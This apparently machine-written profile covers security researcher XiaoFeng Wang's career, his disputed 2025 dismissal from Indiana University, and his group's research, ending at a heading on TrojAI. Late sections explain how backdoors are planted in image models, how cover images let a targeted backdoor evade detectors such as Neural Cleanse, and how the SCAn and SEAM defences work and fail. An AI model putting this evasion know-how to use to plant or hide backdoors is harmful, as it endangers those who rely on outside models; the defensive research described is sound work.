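# XiaoFeng Wang: his career in computer security and his move into AI security

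## Who is XiaoFeng Wang, and what posts has he held?

XiaoFeng Wang is a computer security researcher and a professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He worked at Indiana University Bloomington for more than twenty years, until it dismissed him in March 2025. He joined NTU that July. His main field is systems security, the study of how attackers can break real systems, such as websites, phones, clouds and networks, and how to protect them. He became known for finding flaws in widely used web, payment and phone systems and for studying how to share genetic data safely. His group later began studying the security of machine learning.

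Systems security researchers usually start with a product that people already use. They study how it behaves, often without its source code, and look for a design assumption that an attacker could break. For example, the designers of a phone app may assume that no other app on the phone can tell what the user is doing in it. To show that such an assumption is false, the researchers build a working attack and try it on the real product, normally using their own accounts and devices. They then report the flaw privately to the maker and allow time for a repair before publishing, which is known as responsible disclosure. They typically also measure how many other products share the flaw and propose a defence.

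Security researchers publish mostly at conferences, which in computer science often count for more than journals. The four most prestigious are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). At each, a committee of researchers reviews the submissions and rejects most of them. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Wang lists 194 publications from 1998 to 2024, and ten of the 2024 papers appeared at these four conferences.

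CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science institutions by their publications, has a narrower count. It credited Wang with 92 security papers between 2003 and 2024, while the Indiana colleague with the next highest number had 30, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *IU computer science faculty condemn Xiaofeng Wang's termination in letter* (2025). Both counts include every paper that carries his name. Most of those papers have several authors, and the first author is often a student.

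### Education and posts at Indiana

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 1993 and a master's in the same subject at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 1996. He then worked in Shanghai for about a year and a half, first as a software engineer at a local company and then as an IT specialist at Hewlett-Packard. He earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004. His papers from his time there cover software agents, game theory and defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a service until it stops working.

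Indiana hired him as an assistant professor in August 2004. He became an associate professor in July 2010, a full professor in July 2015, and James H. Rudy Professor, a named chair, in November 2017. His school had several names in that time and is now the Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering. For most of his time there, he taught one course on the security of networked systems and another on malware.

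He also co-directed the university's Center for Security Informatics from 2010 to 2017 and then directed its Center for System Security and Data Privacy. From 2020 to 2022 he ran the master's programme in secure computing. In October 2022 he became the first director of the Center for Distributed Confidential Computing, an eight-institution project, funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), on protecting data while computers process it.

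Accounts differ on whether Wang was still associate dean for research when Indiana University dismissed him. An undated university page still describes him as associate dean, and some reports of his dismissal repeated the title. The Indiana Daily Student's *Over 260 faculty, staff urge IU to undo Xiaofeng Wang's termination* (2025) calls him a former associate dean. Wang gives the most precise dates available, 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024, which put the end of the deanship three months before the dismissal.

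Wang reports taking part in research grants worth $37.35 million in total. He gives $22.85 million as the value of those on which he was a principal investigator, the person who leads a grant and answers for it, and around $10 million as his personal share. The figures differ because of how large projects divide their money. The NSF centre, for example, received $9 million, of which about $3.1 million went to Indiana. Wang also lists a genetics centre funded by the National Institutes of Health at $11.7 million, of which Indiana's part was $415,850. University pages and news reports usually quote the $22.85 million figure, as "nearly $23 million".

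Wang's most important office outside Indiana was in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. He was vice chair of its Special Interest Group on Security, Audit and Control (SIGSAC), which sponsors CCS, from July 2017 to June 2021, and chair from July 2021 to June 2025. He still calls himself the current chair on his homepage, though by the dates in his CV his term has ended. He was also one of the two programme chairs of CCS in 2018 and 2019, who run the committee that selects the papers, and he sat on the corresponding committee of the IEEE symposium in nine years.

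He lists 16 doctoral students who finished at Indiana between 2011 and 2020, two of them co-supervised. Half have held university posts. Kehuan Zhang became a full professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Zhou Li became an assistant professor at the University of California, Irvine, and Luyi Xing joined Amazon before moving into academia. The other half went to companies, mostly large technology firms such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Wang also unofficially advised students at other universities, including Xiaojing Liao, who earned her doctorate at Georgia Tech in 2017 and became his frequent co-author, particularly on cybercrime.

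### Honours

Three societies have made Wang a Fellow. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) chose him "for contributions to system security and genomic privacy". Ken Birkoff noted in the university's announcement that IEEE's board may elect no more than 0.1% of the voting membership in a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) cited his security analysis of computing systems and his work on protecting human genomic data. ACM, which had made him a Distinguished Member in 2021, elected him a Fellow for contributions to systems security and privacy.

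Accounts date these fellowships differently, mostly because societies name a class for one year and announce it or admit its members in another. Wang dates his IEEE fellowship to 2019, but some accounts give 2018, probably because IEEE announces new Fellows late in the year and dates their rank from the following January. He belongs to the AAAS class of 2022 and the ACM class of 2023, but his CV lists these fellowships under 2023 and 2024.

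His awards for particular pieces of research are older. In 2011 he received the Award for Outstanding Research in Privacy Enhancing Technologies (the PET Award) for work on genomic privacy, specifically how much published genetic data can reveal about the people who supplied it. He was also runner-up for the same award that year, for research on side channels in web applications. A side channel is an indirect signal, such as the size or timing of encrypted traffic, that reveals information meant to be hidden. Also in 2011, his work on logic flaws in web applications won the best practical paper award at the IEEE symposium.

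In 2019, NDSS gave Distinguished Paper Awards to two papers he co-authored, one analyzing cybercrime and the other on genomic privacy. He also has several lesser placings at CSAW, a yearly cybersecurity event at New York University. One 2018 finalist was a study of side channels in Apple's iOS. Wang says the study led to a change in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Birkoff, writing for Wang's employer, said his research had "changed the ways the industry builds these systems", and Wang uses nearly the same words on his homepage. The society citations are better evidence of his standing because other researchers nominate and assess the candidates. None of the three citations mentions machine learning, although his group had been publishing on it for some years by the time the AAAS and ACM elected him.

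### The end of the Indiana post

The dispute that ended Wang's time at Indiana began, as far as anyone has reported, in December 2024, when the university asked him why he was listed on a 2017–18 Chinese grant that he had allegedly not disclosed. This account comes from a document by a close collaborator of Wang's, which the Indiana Daily Student described in *IU's investigation on Xiaofeng Wang stems from 2017-18 Chinese grant, document says* (2025). The newspaper could not verify that the grant existed.

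In mid-February 2025 the university's research compliance office told Wang of a misconduct complaint. According to Alex Tanford, who led the Bloomington chapter of the American Association of University Professors and had seen the correspondence, the complaint was that Wang had mislabelled the principal investigator on a grant and failed to disclose co-authors. In Indiana Public Media's *Fired prof accused of research misconduct, FBI involvement unclear*, Tanford called these technical violations that "happen all the time". The university has published no finding on the complaint.

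In early March Wang told his department chair that he had accepted a post in Singapore. The university put him on leave. The collaborator presented the leave as a response to that news. Tanford described it as an interim step consistent with an investigation into possible severe misconduct and, in the broadcaster's paraphrase, "not a prejudgment of guilt".

On 28 March the FBI searched Wang's homes, and that afternoon the provost, Rahul Shrivastav, dismissed him by email. The South China Morning Post quoted the letter in *US cyber expert Wang Xiaofeng took Singapore job before FBI raids*. Shrivastav wrote that the dismissal took effect immediately, that he understood Wang would start a job in Singapore that summer, and that Indiana would not rehire him. He gave no reason in the letter. The university had dismissed Wang's wife, a library analyst, four days earlier. A spokesman told Indiana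 Public Media that the university would not comment on the investigation "at the direction of the FBI".

Faculty members objected mainly to the procedure. Indiana's policy permits the dismissal of tenured professors only for incompetence, serious misconduct or extraordinary financial need. It normally requires a year's notice, or at least ten days' notice for serious personal misconduct, along with a statement of reasons and the opportunity for a hearing. Nineteen computer scientists signed a letter of protest on 2 April and 13 more signed anonymously, as Sandweiss (2025) reported in *IU computer science unit speaks about fired professor*. They argued that an investigation alone could not justify dismissal without due process. A month later, more than 260 faculty and staff asked the provost to reverse the decision and let the faculty's review board hear the case. They wrote that, to their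 knowledge, Wang had received neither the notice nor the statement of reasons.

The department chair, Yuzhen Ye, also defended Wang at a campus rally in April. Ye said that a researcher in China had apparently applied for the grant without Wang's knowledge, and that Wang had explained this to the university and supplied documents (Sandweiss, 2025, *IU department chair says Wang didn't know about undisclosed Chinese research grant*). The university did not respond publicly to Ye's account, which outsiders cannot check without the documents.

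The federal side of the case stayed secret until the autumn. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, asked the court in April to unseal the search warrants. The US attorney opposed the request, arguing that releasing them would damage an ongoing investigation, Indiana Public Media (2025) reported. In June, Wang sought permission to file a brief supporting unsealing, according to WFYI's *Wang moves to join court fight to unseal warrants* (2025).

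The court released the warrants on 3 October 2025. They were dated 21 March, a week before the searches, and listed three suspected offences: false statements, theft or bribery concerning programmes that receive federal funds, and wire fraud. The affidavits, investigators' sworn statements of evidence, stayed sealed because the investigation was continuing, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Unsealed court documents reveal 42 items seized in FBI search* (2025). Indiana Public Media's *Newly unsealed warrant shows search of fired IU professor's homes* (2025) reported that the agents had been looking for grant applications, including drafts and submissions to the NSF. Pfefferkorn told the broadcaster that the documents gave some support to the theory of a link to Chinese funding, and hoped they would quiet talk of espionage, since nobody had publicly accused Wang of it.

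A judge can issue a search warrant on probable cause, a standard far below proof of guilt, so the warrants don't establish that Wang did what investigators suspected. His lawyers said in April 2025 that he faced no pending charges. The newest report on the case, the Indiana Daily Student's *The FBI searched her homes a year ago* (April 2026), mentions no charges either.

### Nanyang Technological University

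Wang took up the Singapore post in July 2025. NTU's *New Faculty at CCDS (2025)*, a list of that year's arrivals at its College of Computing and Data Science, describes him as a professor of cybersecurity. It lists his research interests, starting with confidential computing (protecting data while computers process it) and "Trustworthy AI and AI-Powered Security Analysis", followed by health care, mobile networks and cybercrime. It also credits him with a Distinguished Paper Award at CCS in 2025.

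He soon had administrative duties again. NTU's *Computing Faculty* page lists him as President's Chair Professor and Associate Vice President for Cybersecurity, and since 1 January 2026 he has also headed the college's Division of Computing. The college has eight computing research groups, in areas from computer graphics to quantum computation. Wang's research falls under the security and cryptography group, which Professor Liu Yang leads.

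## What did his group find about websites, phones and genetic data?

Wang's group repeatedly showed that common protections covered less than their designers assumed. Between 2009 and 2015 it found encrypted websites that leaked private data, stores that shipped goods without full payment, apps that could take over each other's data, and medical studies whose published averages could reveal who had taken part. The group also worked on defences, particularly hardware that protects data during computation.

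### Encrypted web traffic

Websites that handle private data usually encrypt their traffic so that someone watching the network cannot read it, but the watcher can still see the size and timing of each message. This kind of indirect leak is called a side channel. Researchers had known for years that message sizes could reveal which page a person visited. In *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (2010), Chen, Wang and colleagues wrote that web companies seemed to neglect the problem, presumably because there was little evidence that it harmed anyone except users of anonymity services.

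Shuo Chen of Microsoft Research wrote the paper with Wang and two of Wang's doctoral students, Rui Wang and Kehuan Zhang. They argued that interactive websites had made the leak much more serious, because such sites send a small message after almost every click or keystroke. They studied the search engines of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, as well as a health-records site, a tax-preparation site and an investment site. They disguised the names of the last three because some of the companies asked them to.

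The health site suggested illnesses as the user typed, sending a new list after each letter. The size of the list depended on the letters typed so far and was the same for every user, so an attacker could type into their own account, note the sizes and match them with a victim's traffic. Every first letter produced a different size except "h" and "m", which could nearly always be distinguished by the second letter.

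The authors measured a leak by how much it reduces the number of possibilities. If a person could have any of k illnesses, and one message cuts that number by a factor of α and later messages cut it by a further factor of β, then k/(αβ) illnesses remain. In a made-up example, 2,000 illnesses and factors of 20 and 25 would leave four. Because the factors multiply, several weak clues can together narrow the possibilities to one.

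The tax site leaked income less directly. Its income form had too many boxes for the size of the traffic to reveal much, but the site later used the total income to decide which tax credits to offer, and the traffic differed with the result. For example, a married couple with two children, filing jointly, got the full child credit if they earned less than $110,000, part of it up to $150,000 and none above that. An eavesdropper who could tell these outcomes apart knew the couple's income range. By combining several credits and deductions, the researchers could distinguish 15 ranges.

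On the investment site, the leak came from a pie chart of how a customer had divided money among three funds. There were 79,401 possible charts, and their file sizes all fell within about 200 bytes of each other, so the size of one chart revealed little. But the site redrew the chart every day as fund prices changed, and the prices were public. In a simulation with charts they generated themselves, the researchers could usually find the exact division from the chart's size on four different days.

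Encrypted Wi-Fi had the same weakness. The researchers wrote a program that could let a stranger outside an office building recover the words employees typed into a search engine.

The obvious fix is padding, or adding meaningless bytes so that messages look alike. On the health site, rounding every message up to a multiple of 512 bytes increased traffic by 32%, and an attacker watching someone choose from a menu could still narrow the possible illnesses by a factor of 11. On the tax site, padding individual messages left at least seven income ranges visible, because people who qualified for a deduction had to answer extra questions. Hiding the extra questions too would have increased traffic more than 200-fold.

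Chen and colleagues concluded that developers would have to find and fix the leaks in each application separately. They notified all the affected companies but reported no repairs. Later that year, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2010) presented techniques for detecting such leaks automatically and estimating how much information each one reveals.

### Online payments

Many online stores send customers to a payment service such as PayPal, which collects the money and notifies the store. Rui Wang was the first author of *How to Shop for Free Online* (2011), a study of how these arrangements fail, written with XiaoFeng Wang and with Chen and Shaz Qadeer of Microsoft Research. A store should mark an order as paid only if the shopper has paid the right amount, to the right store, for that particular order. But the store and the payment service each see only part of the transaction, and many of the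 messages between them pass through the shopper's browser, where the shopper can alter them. The researchers found that each side often left a necessary check to the other.

NopCommerce, a popular open-source program for running a store, checked with PayPal that a shopper had paid for an order but did not compare the amount with the price. In a test shop on their own server, the researchers bought a $17.76 item for $1.76, and the shop's invoice showed full payment. With Amazon's payment service, NopCommerce did not check who had received the money. A shopper could open a seller account, pay themselves and have Amazon send the confirmation to the store. The store accepted the confirmation because Amazon's signature on it was genuine.

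Interspire, commercial software used by more than 15,000 businesses, had a flaw in each of the four payment methods the researchers examined. With Google's service, for example, a shopper could add goods to the basket after the store issued the bill but before paying it, and the store would then mark the whole basket as paid. The researchers also found flaws at two large retailers, Buy.com and JR.com, without seeing their code. Buy.com would accept the record of a completed payment for one order as proof of payment for another.

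Amazon had also made a mistake in the code it gave stores for checking that payment messages came from Amazon. Each message included the address of a certificate for verifying its signature, but the code did not check that the certificate belonged to Amazon. An attacker could therefore sign a false message and supply a matching certificate.

To test whether ordinary accounting would catch such attacks, the researchers placed at least eight orders at real stores, with advice from a university lawyer. They cancelled orders, returned goods or paid what they owed, so that no store lost money. One small store noticed an underpayment and asked for the remaining $9.74. The researchers told Buy.com that they had not paid for a $5.99 alcohol tester, but the company replied that its records showed payment.

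The companies fixed all the flaws. Amazon released corrected code 15 days after the report and announced that its servers would start rejecting requests from the old code about six weeks after that. The researchers also studied how hard it would be for developers to catch such errors themselves. They wrote a simplified model of Interspire's checkout and ran an automatic checker on it. The checker found every flaw they had found by hand and some new attacks, but it could not rule out attacks with longer sequences of steps.

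### Android and Apple devices

Phones and newer computers run most apps in a sandbox, a restricted space that should stop one app from reading another's data. Luyi Xing, one of Wang's doctoral students, was first author of two studies on how malicious apps could get around this protection.

In *Upgrading Your Android, Elevating My Malware* (2014), Xing, Pan and colleagues examined what happens when a phone installs a new version of Android. One upgrade, from version 4.0.4 to 4.1.2, involved 15,525 files. The upgrade software had to install them without damaging the user's apps and data, so it often kept settings already on the phone. Its designers had not allowed for a malicious app putting those settings there in advance.

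Android identifies permissions by name, and new versions add permissions. A malicious app on a phone running an older version could define a permission under a name that only a later version would use, such as the one for adding voicemails. The name gave the app no power at first, so the user saw no warning. After the upgrade, the app held the real permission and could even change that permission's settings.

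The researchers found six flaws of this kind. Depending on the phone, an attacker could use them to read call logs, send text messages or replace Google Calendar with a malicious app. Using a program-checking tool, the researchers confirmed the flaws in every official version of Android and in all 3,522 versions they inspected from Samsung, LG and HTC. They reported the problem to Google and other manufacturers, and were still helping to fix it when they wrote the paper. Nearly a billion Android devices were in use, too many to patch quickly, so the team also built a scanner, SecUP, to find installed apps that could exploit the next upgrade.

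*Cracking App Isolation on Apple* (2015) examined the features that let apps on Apple's systems share data or communicate. Xing, Bai and colleagues found that in most cases neither the operating system nor the apps properly checked the identity of the other party. Xiaolong Bai was at Tsinghua University, and Xiaojing Liao was also an author.

One of these features was the keychain, which stores passwords on a Mac. When an app saved a password, it normally looked for an existing entry with the right labels and reused any it found. A malicious app could create that entry first and give both itself and the other app access. The other app would then save the user's password where the attacker could read it. The researchers later found that a malicious app could also delete an existing entry and create its own to replace it.

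Another flaw exposed apps' private folders on the Mac. Each folder took its name from an identifier, and Apple's store checked that no two apps had the same one. But the store did not fully apply this check to the smaller programs inside an app. An attacker could give one of these programs the identifier of Evernote, a note-taking app, and read the user's notes.

On iPhones, the main weakness was in the links that apps use to open one another. If two apps claimed the same type of link, the system gave it to whichever had registered last. So a malicious app could receive another app's login token, a code that gives access to an account.

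The researchers submitted their attack apps to Apple's stores to test whether reviewers would stop them. Apple approved the apps, and the researchers immediately withdrew them. In tests, the apps captured an iCloud login token, a Facebook password saved in Chrome and photos from WeChat. The team then collected 1,612 free Mac apps and 200 iPhone apps and scanned those that used the vulnerable features. At least 88.6% of the scanned apps were open to attack. Because automatic scans can make mistakes, the team also checked samples by hand. They could attack 18 of the 20 sampled keychain apps and all the apps sampled for the other features.

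Macs had more of these flaws than iPhones, largely because Mac apps can share more. "OS X provides a richer functionality," Wang said in the CIO article *Zero-day exploit lets App Store malware steal OS X and iOS passwords*.

The team reported the keychain flaw to Apple in October 2014, and Apple said it needed six months to fix it. By the test version of OS X 10.10.4, Apple had made the label of the iCloud entry hard to guess. An attacker could still find the existing entry and replace it, and the labels for other services, such as Gmail, remained predictable. Xing and colleagues thought a full repair would need app developers as well as Apple, because often only the developer knows which other apps should have access.

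### Genetic data

Wang's work on genetic privacy began with the statistics that medical researchers publish. In a genome-wide association study, researchers look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease than in others. They report how common each variant is in the group, but not anyone's DNA, and many assumed these averages revealed nothing about individuals.

Nils Homer and colleagues showed otherwise in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008). Their test is a form of membership inference, which uses published statistics or a trained machine learning model to work out whether a given person's data was in the underlying dataset. Membership can be sensitive because, for example, someone in the patient group of a diabetes study presumably has diabetes.

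The attacker needs the person's DNA profile and compares it with both the study group and the general population. At each genetic site, the test calculates:

|person's value − population frequency| − |person's value − study frequency|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person's value at one site is 1, the population frequency is 0.30 and the study frequency is 0.35. The person is closer to the study group by 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05. At another site, the person's value is 0 and the frequencies are 0.50 and 0.52, which gives 0.50 − 0.52 = −0.02 and brings the running total to 0.03.

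Two sites are too few to show that someone took part, because any group differs from the general population by chance. But in a study of 100 people, each participant's DNA makes up one hundredth of every average and pulls it slightly towards their own value. Over many thousands of sites, the differences tend to cancel out for an outsider but add up to a positive total for a participant. The comparison works properly only if the population figures come from people of similar ancestry.

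The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such statistics from open databases. Journal articles still seemed fairly safe because they usually gave figures for far fewer genetic sites. Rui Wang, Yong Li, XiaoFeng Wang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Learning Your Identity and Disease from Research Papers* (2009). One co-author, Haixu Tang, a bioinformatics researcher at Indiana, became a regular collaborator of XiaoFeng Wang.

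They made the earlier test much more powerful by using correlations between sites. People tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, and researchers often publish how strongly the variants at two sites are correlated. Two hundred sites form 19,900 pairs, which overlap and so are not independent, but still add a great deal of information. With these correlations, they could detect a participant from statistics on a couple of hundred sites.

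They also showed that an attacker could sometimes reconstruct participants' DNA from the statistics. Suppose that, in a group of ten, three people carry variant A, two carry variant B and two carry both. Then everyone with B also has A, and exactly one person has A without B. With enough such figures, only one set of individual sequences may fit them all. The sequences would not include names, so an attacker would still need another way to identify the people.

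The authors tested both attacks on real genomes from HapMap, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. The attacks could succeed even when the published figures were imprecise and some were missing.

Scientists need to share the statistics that cause this problem, so no software update could solve it. Wang and colleagues at Indiana and the University of California, San Diego, later founded the iDASH genome privacy competition, first held in 2014. The organizers set tasks involving genetic data, and teams compete to perform them without exposing individuals. In some tasks, teams add random noise to statistics before releasing them. In others, they use homomorphic encryption, which lets them calculate with data while it stays encrypted. Wang says the purpose is to narrow the gap between security research and the practical needs of biomedicine. He was also a founder of GenoPri, a workshop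 on genome privacy, according to Birkoff.

### Protecting data during computation

Calculating with encrypted data is slow, so Wang's group also studied trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor that protect code and data even from the machine's operator. For example, a hospital could send encrypted genomes to a rented cloud computer, which would decrypt them only inside the protected part. Intel's version was Software Guard Extensions (SGX), and the iDASH competition included an SGX task in 2017.

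That year the group also published evidence that SGX leaks information. *Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (2017), by Wenhao Wang, Guoxing Chen, Xiaorui Pan and colleagues including XiaoFeng Wang and Tang, examined how SGX handles memory. The operating system cannot read a protected program's data, but it manages the program's memory and can see which parts the program uses. If a program uses one part of memory when a digit of a secret key is 1 and another part when it is 0, the operating system can infer the key from the pattern.

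Researchers already knew of an attack in which the operating system repeatedly interrupts the program to observe this pattern, and most proposed defences focused on that attack. Wang's group identified eight possible sources of leaks in SGX's memory system. They recovered a secret signing key without the frequent interruptions, so a defence that only looked for those could miss the attack. By combining two of the sources, they could also follow a program's memory use in steps of 64 bytes instead of the usual 4,096-byte pages. Intel had not promised that SGX would stop side channels and left developers to write programs that avoid them.

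The Center for Distributed Confidential Computing, the NSF project that Wang directed from 2022, aims to make trusted execution environments practical across many machines. Indiana led the project, with Carnegie Mellon, Duke, Ohio State, Penn State, Purdue, Spelman and Yale as partners. The grant runs until September 2027. Wang says the goal is to lay the technological foundations for protecting data while it is in use, both in the cloud and on "edge" computers nearer to where people produce it. He considers this critical to progress in AI.

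AI is a demanding case because developers often train and run large models on many machines that belong to someone else. A hospital may want to use a company's model without revealing patient records, while the company may want to keep the model secret. Protecting both takes more than securing one processor, because the machines also have to verify each other's software and protect the data that passes between them.

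Wang dates the end of his directorship to the day Indiana dismissed him in March 2025, and names no successor.

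## How did his group come to study the security of machine learning?

Wang began his research career in artificial intelligence, moved into security and later returned to machine learning. As a doctoral student he studied how software agents learn to cooperate. At Indiana, his group used machine learning to find flaws in other systems and, from 2018, published attacks on machine learning systems themselves. Its most sustained work in this area was on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model.

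### Agents that learn together

At Carnegie Mellon, Wang worked with Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist who studies game theory and AI. They published papers in 2002 and 2003 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Both papers were about agents that must coordinate without knowing what results their choices will bring. For example, two robots meeting in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but otherwise they collide. Each robot can learn from experience, but the other is learning at the same time, so a choice that worked before may stop working.

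The 2002 paper gave a learning method for agents that share a goal, and the 2003 paper dealt with agents that prefer different outcomes. In 2002, Wang also gave an invited talk at a workshop on multi-agent learning. After moving to Indiana, he worked mainly on security.

### Finding flaws in written specifications

Mobile networks follow long written specifications, and a mistake in one can affect every product built from it. In "Bookworm Game" (2021), Wang and his co-authors, including Kai Chen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Haixu Tang, used language-processing software to search the LTE (4G) specifications for sentences describing risky actions, such as ending a procedure after a certain event. They then tested whether an attacker could cause the event.

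The group had used a similar approach in 2019 on the developer guides of payment services. In 2022 it analyzed proposed changes to mobile standards, and in 2023 it built tests of whether LTE products follow the standard. The NSF supported this research with a $1.2 million grant from July 2022. Wang gives Indiana's share as $550,000.

### Misleading speech recognisers and testing models for private data

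The group also studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model misreads them. In "CommanderSong" (2018), the researchers hid voice commands in songs so that a speech recogniser would pick them up while a person heard music. They had full access to the recogniser's internal workings, which an attacker would not normally have. "Devil's Whisper" (2020) extended the attack to commercial devices whose workings were secret. Kai Chen co-authored both papers.

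Also in 2020, Wang, Haixu Tang, Kai Chen and others extended membership inference from genetic statistics to machine learning models, asking whether a model's answers could reveal that a particular record was in its training data. They considered an attacker who targets the most exposed records instead of guessing about everyone. Such an attacker may put some people at risk even when the model seems safe on average.

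### Backdoors

A backdoor, also called a trojan, takes effect only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A face recognition system might work normally except that it identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as an administrator. An attacker can plant the backdoor by tampering with the training process or by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it because the test images do not contain the trigger. The danger is greatest for organizations that use models or data from outsiders, since they often cannot check how the model was trained.

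Di Tang, then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, led the group's first major study of the problem. Wang, Haixu Tang and Wang's former student Kehuan Zhang co-wrote the paper. They posted it online in August 2019 and published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021.

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that existing detectors relied on a weakness of ordinary backdoors, whose trigger overwhelms everything else in the image. To test this, they first attacked a model trained on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. They pasted a trigger onto 200 images from a single class, labelled them as another class and added them to the training data. The resulting model misclassified more than half of all images carrying the trigger, whatever sign they showed. When the researchers pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to none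 of the classes, the model gave at least 98.7% of them the attacker's label.

An attacker could avoid this pattern by adding "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model then learns that the trigger matters only on images from one source class. When attack images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 1%, the attack worked on 98% of source-class images, and the model misclassified only 4.7% of trigger-carrying images from other classes.

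This targeted attack defeated four well-known detectors. One of them, Neural Cleanse, looks for an unusually small pattern that would make a model assign any image to a given class. It flagged the attacker's target class in only 89 of 1,376 poisoned models.

### How the detector in "Demon in the Variant" works

Tang and colleagues then built a detector, SCAn, that compares classes with one another. It uses the model's internal representation of each image, a long list of numbers that the network produces just before its final decision. SCAn treats this list as the sum of two parts:

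representation = identity of the class + variation of the image

In face recognition, the identity is what makes a person recognisable, and the variation includes pose and expression. The key assumption is that variation follows the same pattern in every class; for example, different people smile and turn their heads in similar ways. SCAn can therefore learn normal variation from a small set of clean images covering many classes.

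Images in a clean class should share one identity and scatter around a single centre. A poisoned class should have two centres, because it contains both its own images and the attacker's, which originally belonged to another class. The two groups may overlap too much for simple clustering to separate them, but knowing how images normally vary makes the difference easier to detect.

For each class, SCAn first divides the images into two groups at random. It estimates the centre of each group, finds the boundary that best separates them and reassigns the images accordingly. It repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. It then calculates how much better two centres fit the images than one:

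J = sum over all images of (squared distance from the single centre − squared distance from the centre of the image's group)

The distances are scaled by the normal variation, so a large difference in pose, for example, counts for little if poses usually differ that much. J is a likelihood-ratio statistic, a standard way of comparing how well two explanations fit the same data.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each image has a single value and the normal variation has a variance of 1. A clean class has the values 2, 2, 4 and 4. The squared distances add up to 4 from one centre, at 3, and to 0 from two centres, at 2 and 4, so J is 4. A poisoned class has the values −1, 1, 5 and 7. The squared distances add up to 40 from one centre, again at 3, and to 4 from two centres, at 0 and 6, so J is 36.

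Even a clean class fits two centres slightly better than one. SCAn therefore compares each class's score with the median for all classes and flags any class whose score is far outside the usual spread.

The table gives the share of clean classes that each detector wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of poisoned ones. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The Activation Clustering detector looks for two groups within each class without using information from the other classes.

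| Detector | Ordinary backdoor, traffic signs | Targeted backdoor, traffic signs | Targeted backdoor, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 21.1% |

SCAn can also check images one at a time while a model is in use, though it needs about 50 attack images before it becomes reliable. The researchers tried to defeat it by repeatedly adjusting the trigger, but had made no real progress after 10,000 attempts, which took a month on two graphics processors.

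The method needs some clean data, although 0.3% of the dataset was enough in tests with one trigger. With 1% of the dataset, it began to miss poisoned classes when an attacker used eight or more triggers aimed at different classes. It also needs examples of the attack, so it cannot find a backdoor from the model alone. Tang and colleagues tested it only on images.

### Making a model forget

A backdoor still has to be removed after it is detected, and retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. The obvious alternative, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of clean examples), often leaves the backdoor in place because a backdoored model already classifies clean examples correctly. With few errors to correct, the training barely changes the model's internal settings.

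In *Selective Amnesia* (2022), Rui Zhu, Di Tang, Wang, Haixu Tang and colleagues found a way around this problem. Zhu and Di Tang contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. The method, SEAM, uses catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. AI researchers usually try to prevent such forgetting.

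SEAM first trains the model on a few clean images with randomly chosen wrong labels until its accuracy collapses, which for a ten-class task means falling below 20%. By then the model has lost both its normal skill and the backdoor. SEAM then trains it on a separate set of clean, correctly labeled images until it regains 97% of its original accuracy. These images do not contain the trigger, so they do not teach the model the backdoor again.

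Recovery is fast because the wrong labels mainly change the layers near the network's output. The earlier layers, which pick out basic features of an image, stay mostly intact. The researchers also studied the first step in a simplified mathematical model of neural networks, where the amount of forgetting depends on the gap between the labels and the network's current answers. Correct labels leave almost no gap, while random wrong labels make it as large as possible for a given set of images.

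They measured success with a score they called fidelity:

fidelity = (accuracy afterwards − attack success afterwards) / accuracy before

For example, treatment lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95.11% to 94.25%, and the attack then worked 3.67% of the time, giving a fidelity of 95.24%. This was the lowest fidelity in the main tests, which covered two kinds of attack on models for handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Before treatment, the attacks had worked almost every time. In these tests, SEAM used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery.

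The paper also reports tests of the method on thousands of image and language models from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoors, using clean data equal to about 0.1% of each training set. Fidelity averaged around 90%, and treatment took less than a minute per model. Fine-pruning, an earlier method that removes suspicious parts of the network and then fine-tunes the rest, scored between 63% and 73% and took more than half an hour.

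SEAM suppresses a backdoor but does not completely erase it, and an attacker could revive it by contaminating more than 4% of the data in a later round of fine-tuning. Fidelity also fell from 98.2% to 65% when 1% of the recovery images carried the trigger.

Some backdoors survived SEAM. Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to make images with and without the trigger look alike inside the model, still worked about 22% of the time. Its designers reported that it could also evade SCAn. SEAM did worse against "natural" backdoors, which arise by accident during training. These still worked 43% to 60% of the time. Using recovery images that the model had not seen in training reduced this to about 29% to 34%. An attacker who controls training could also defeat SEAM by putting the backdoor in a separate network inside the model, but Zhu and colleagues noted that the unusual structure would be easy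 to spot.

### TrojAI and the 2022 challenge

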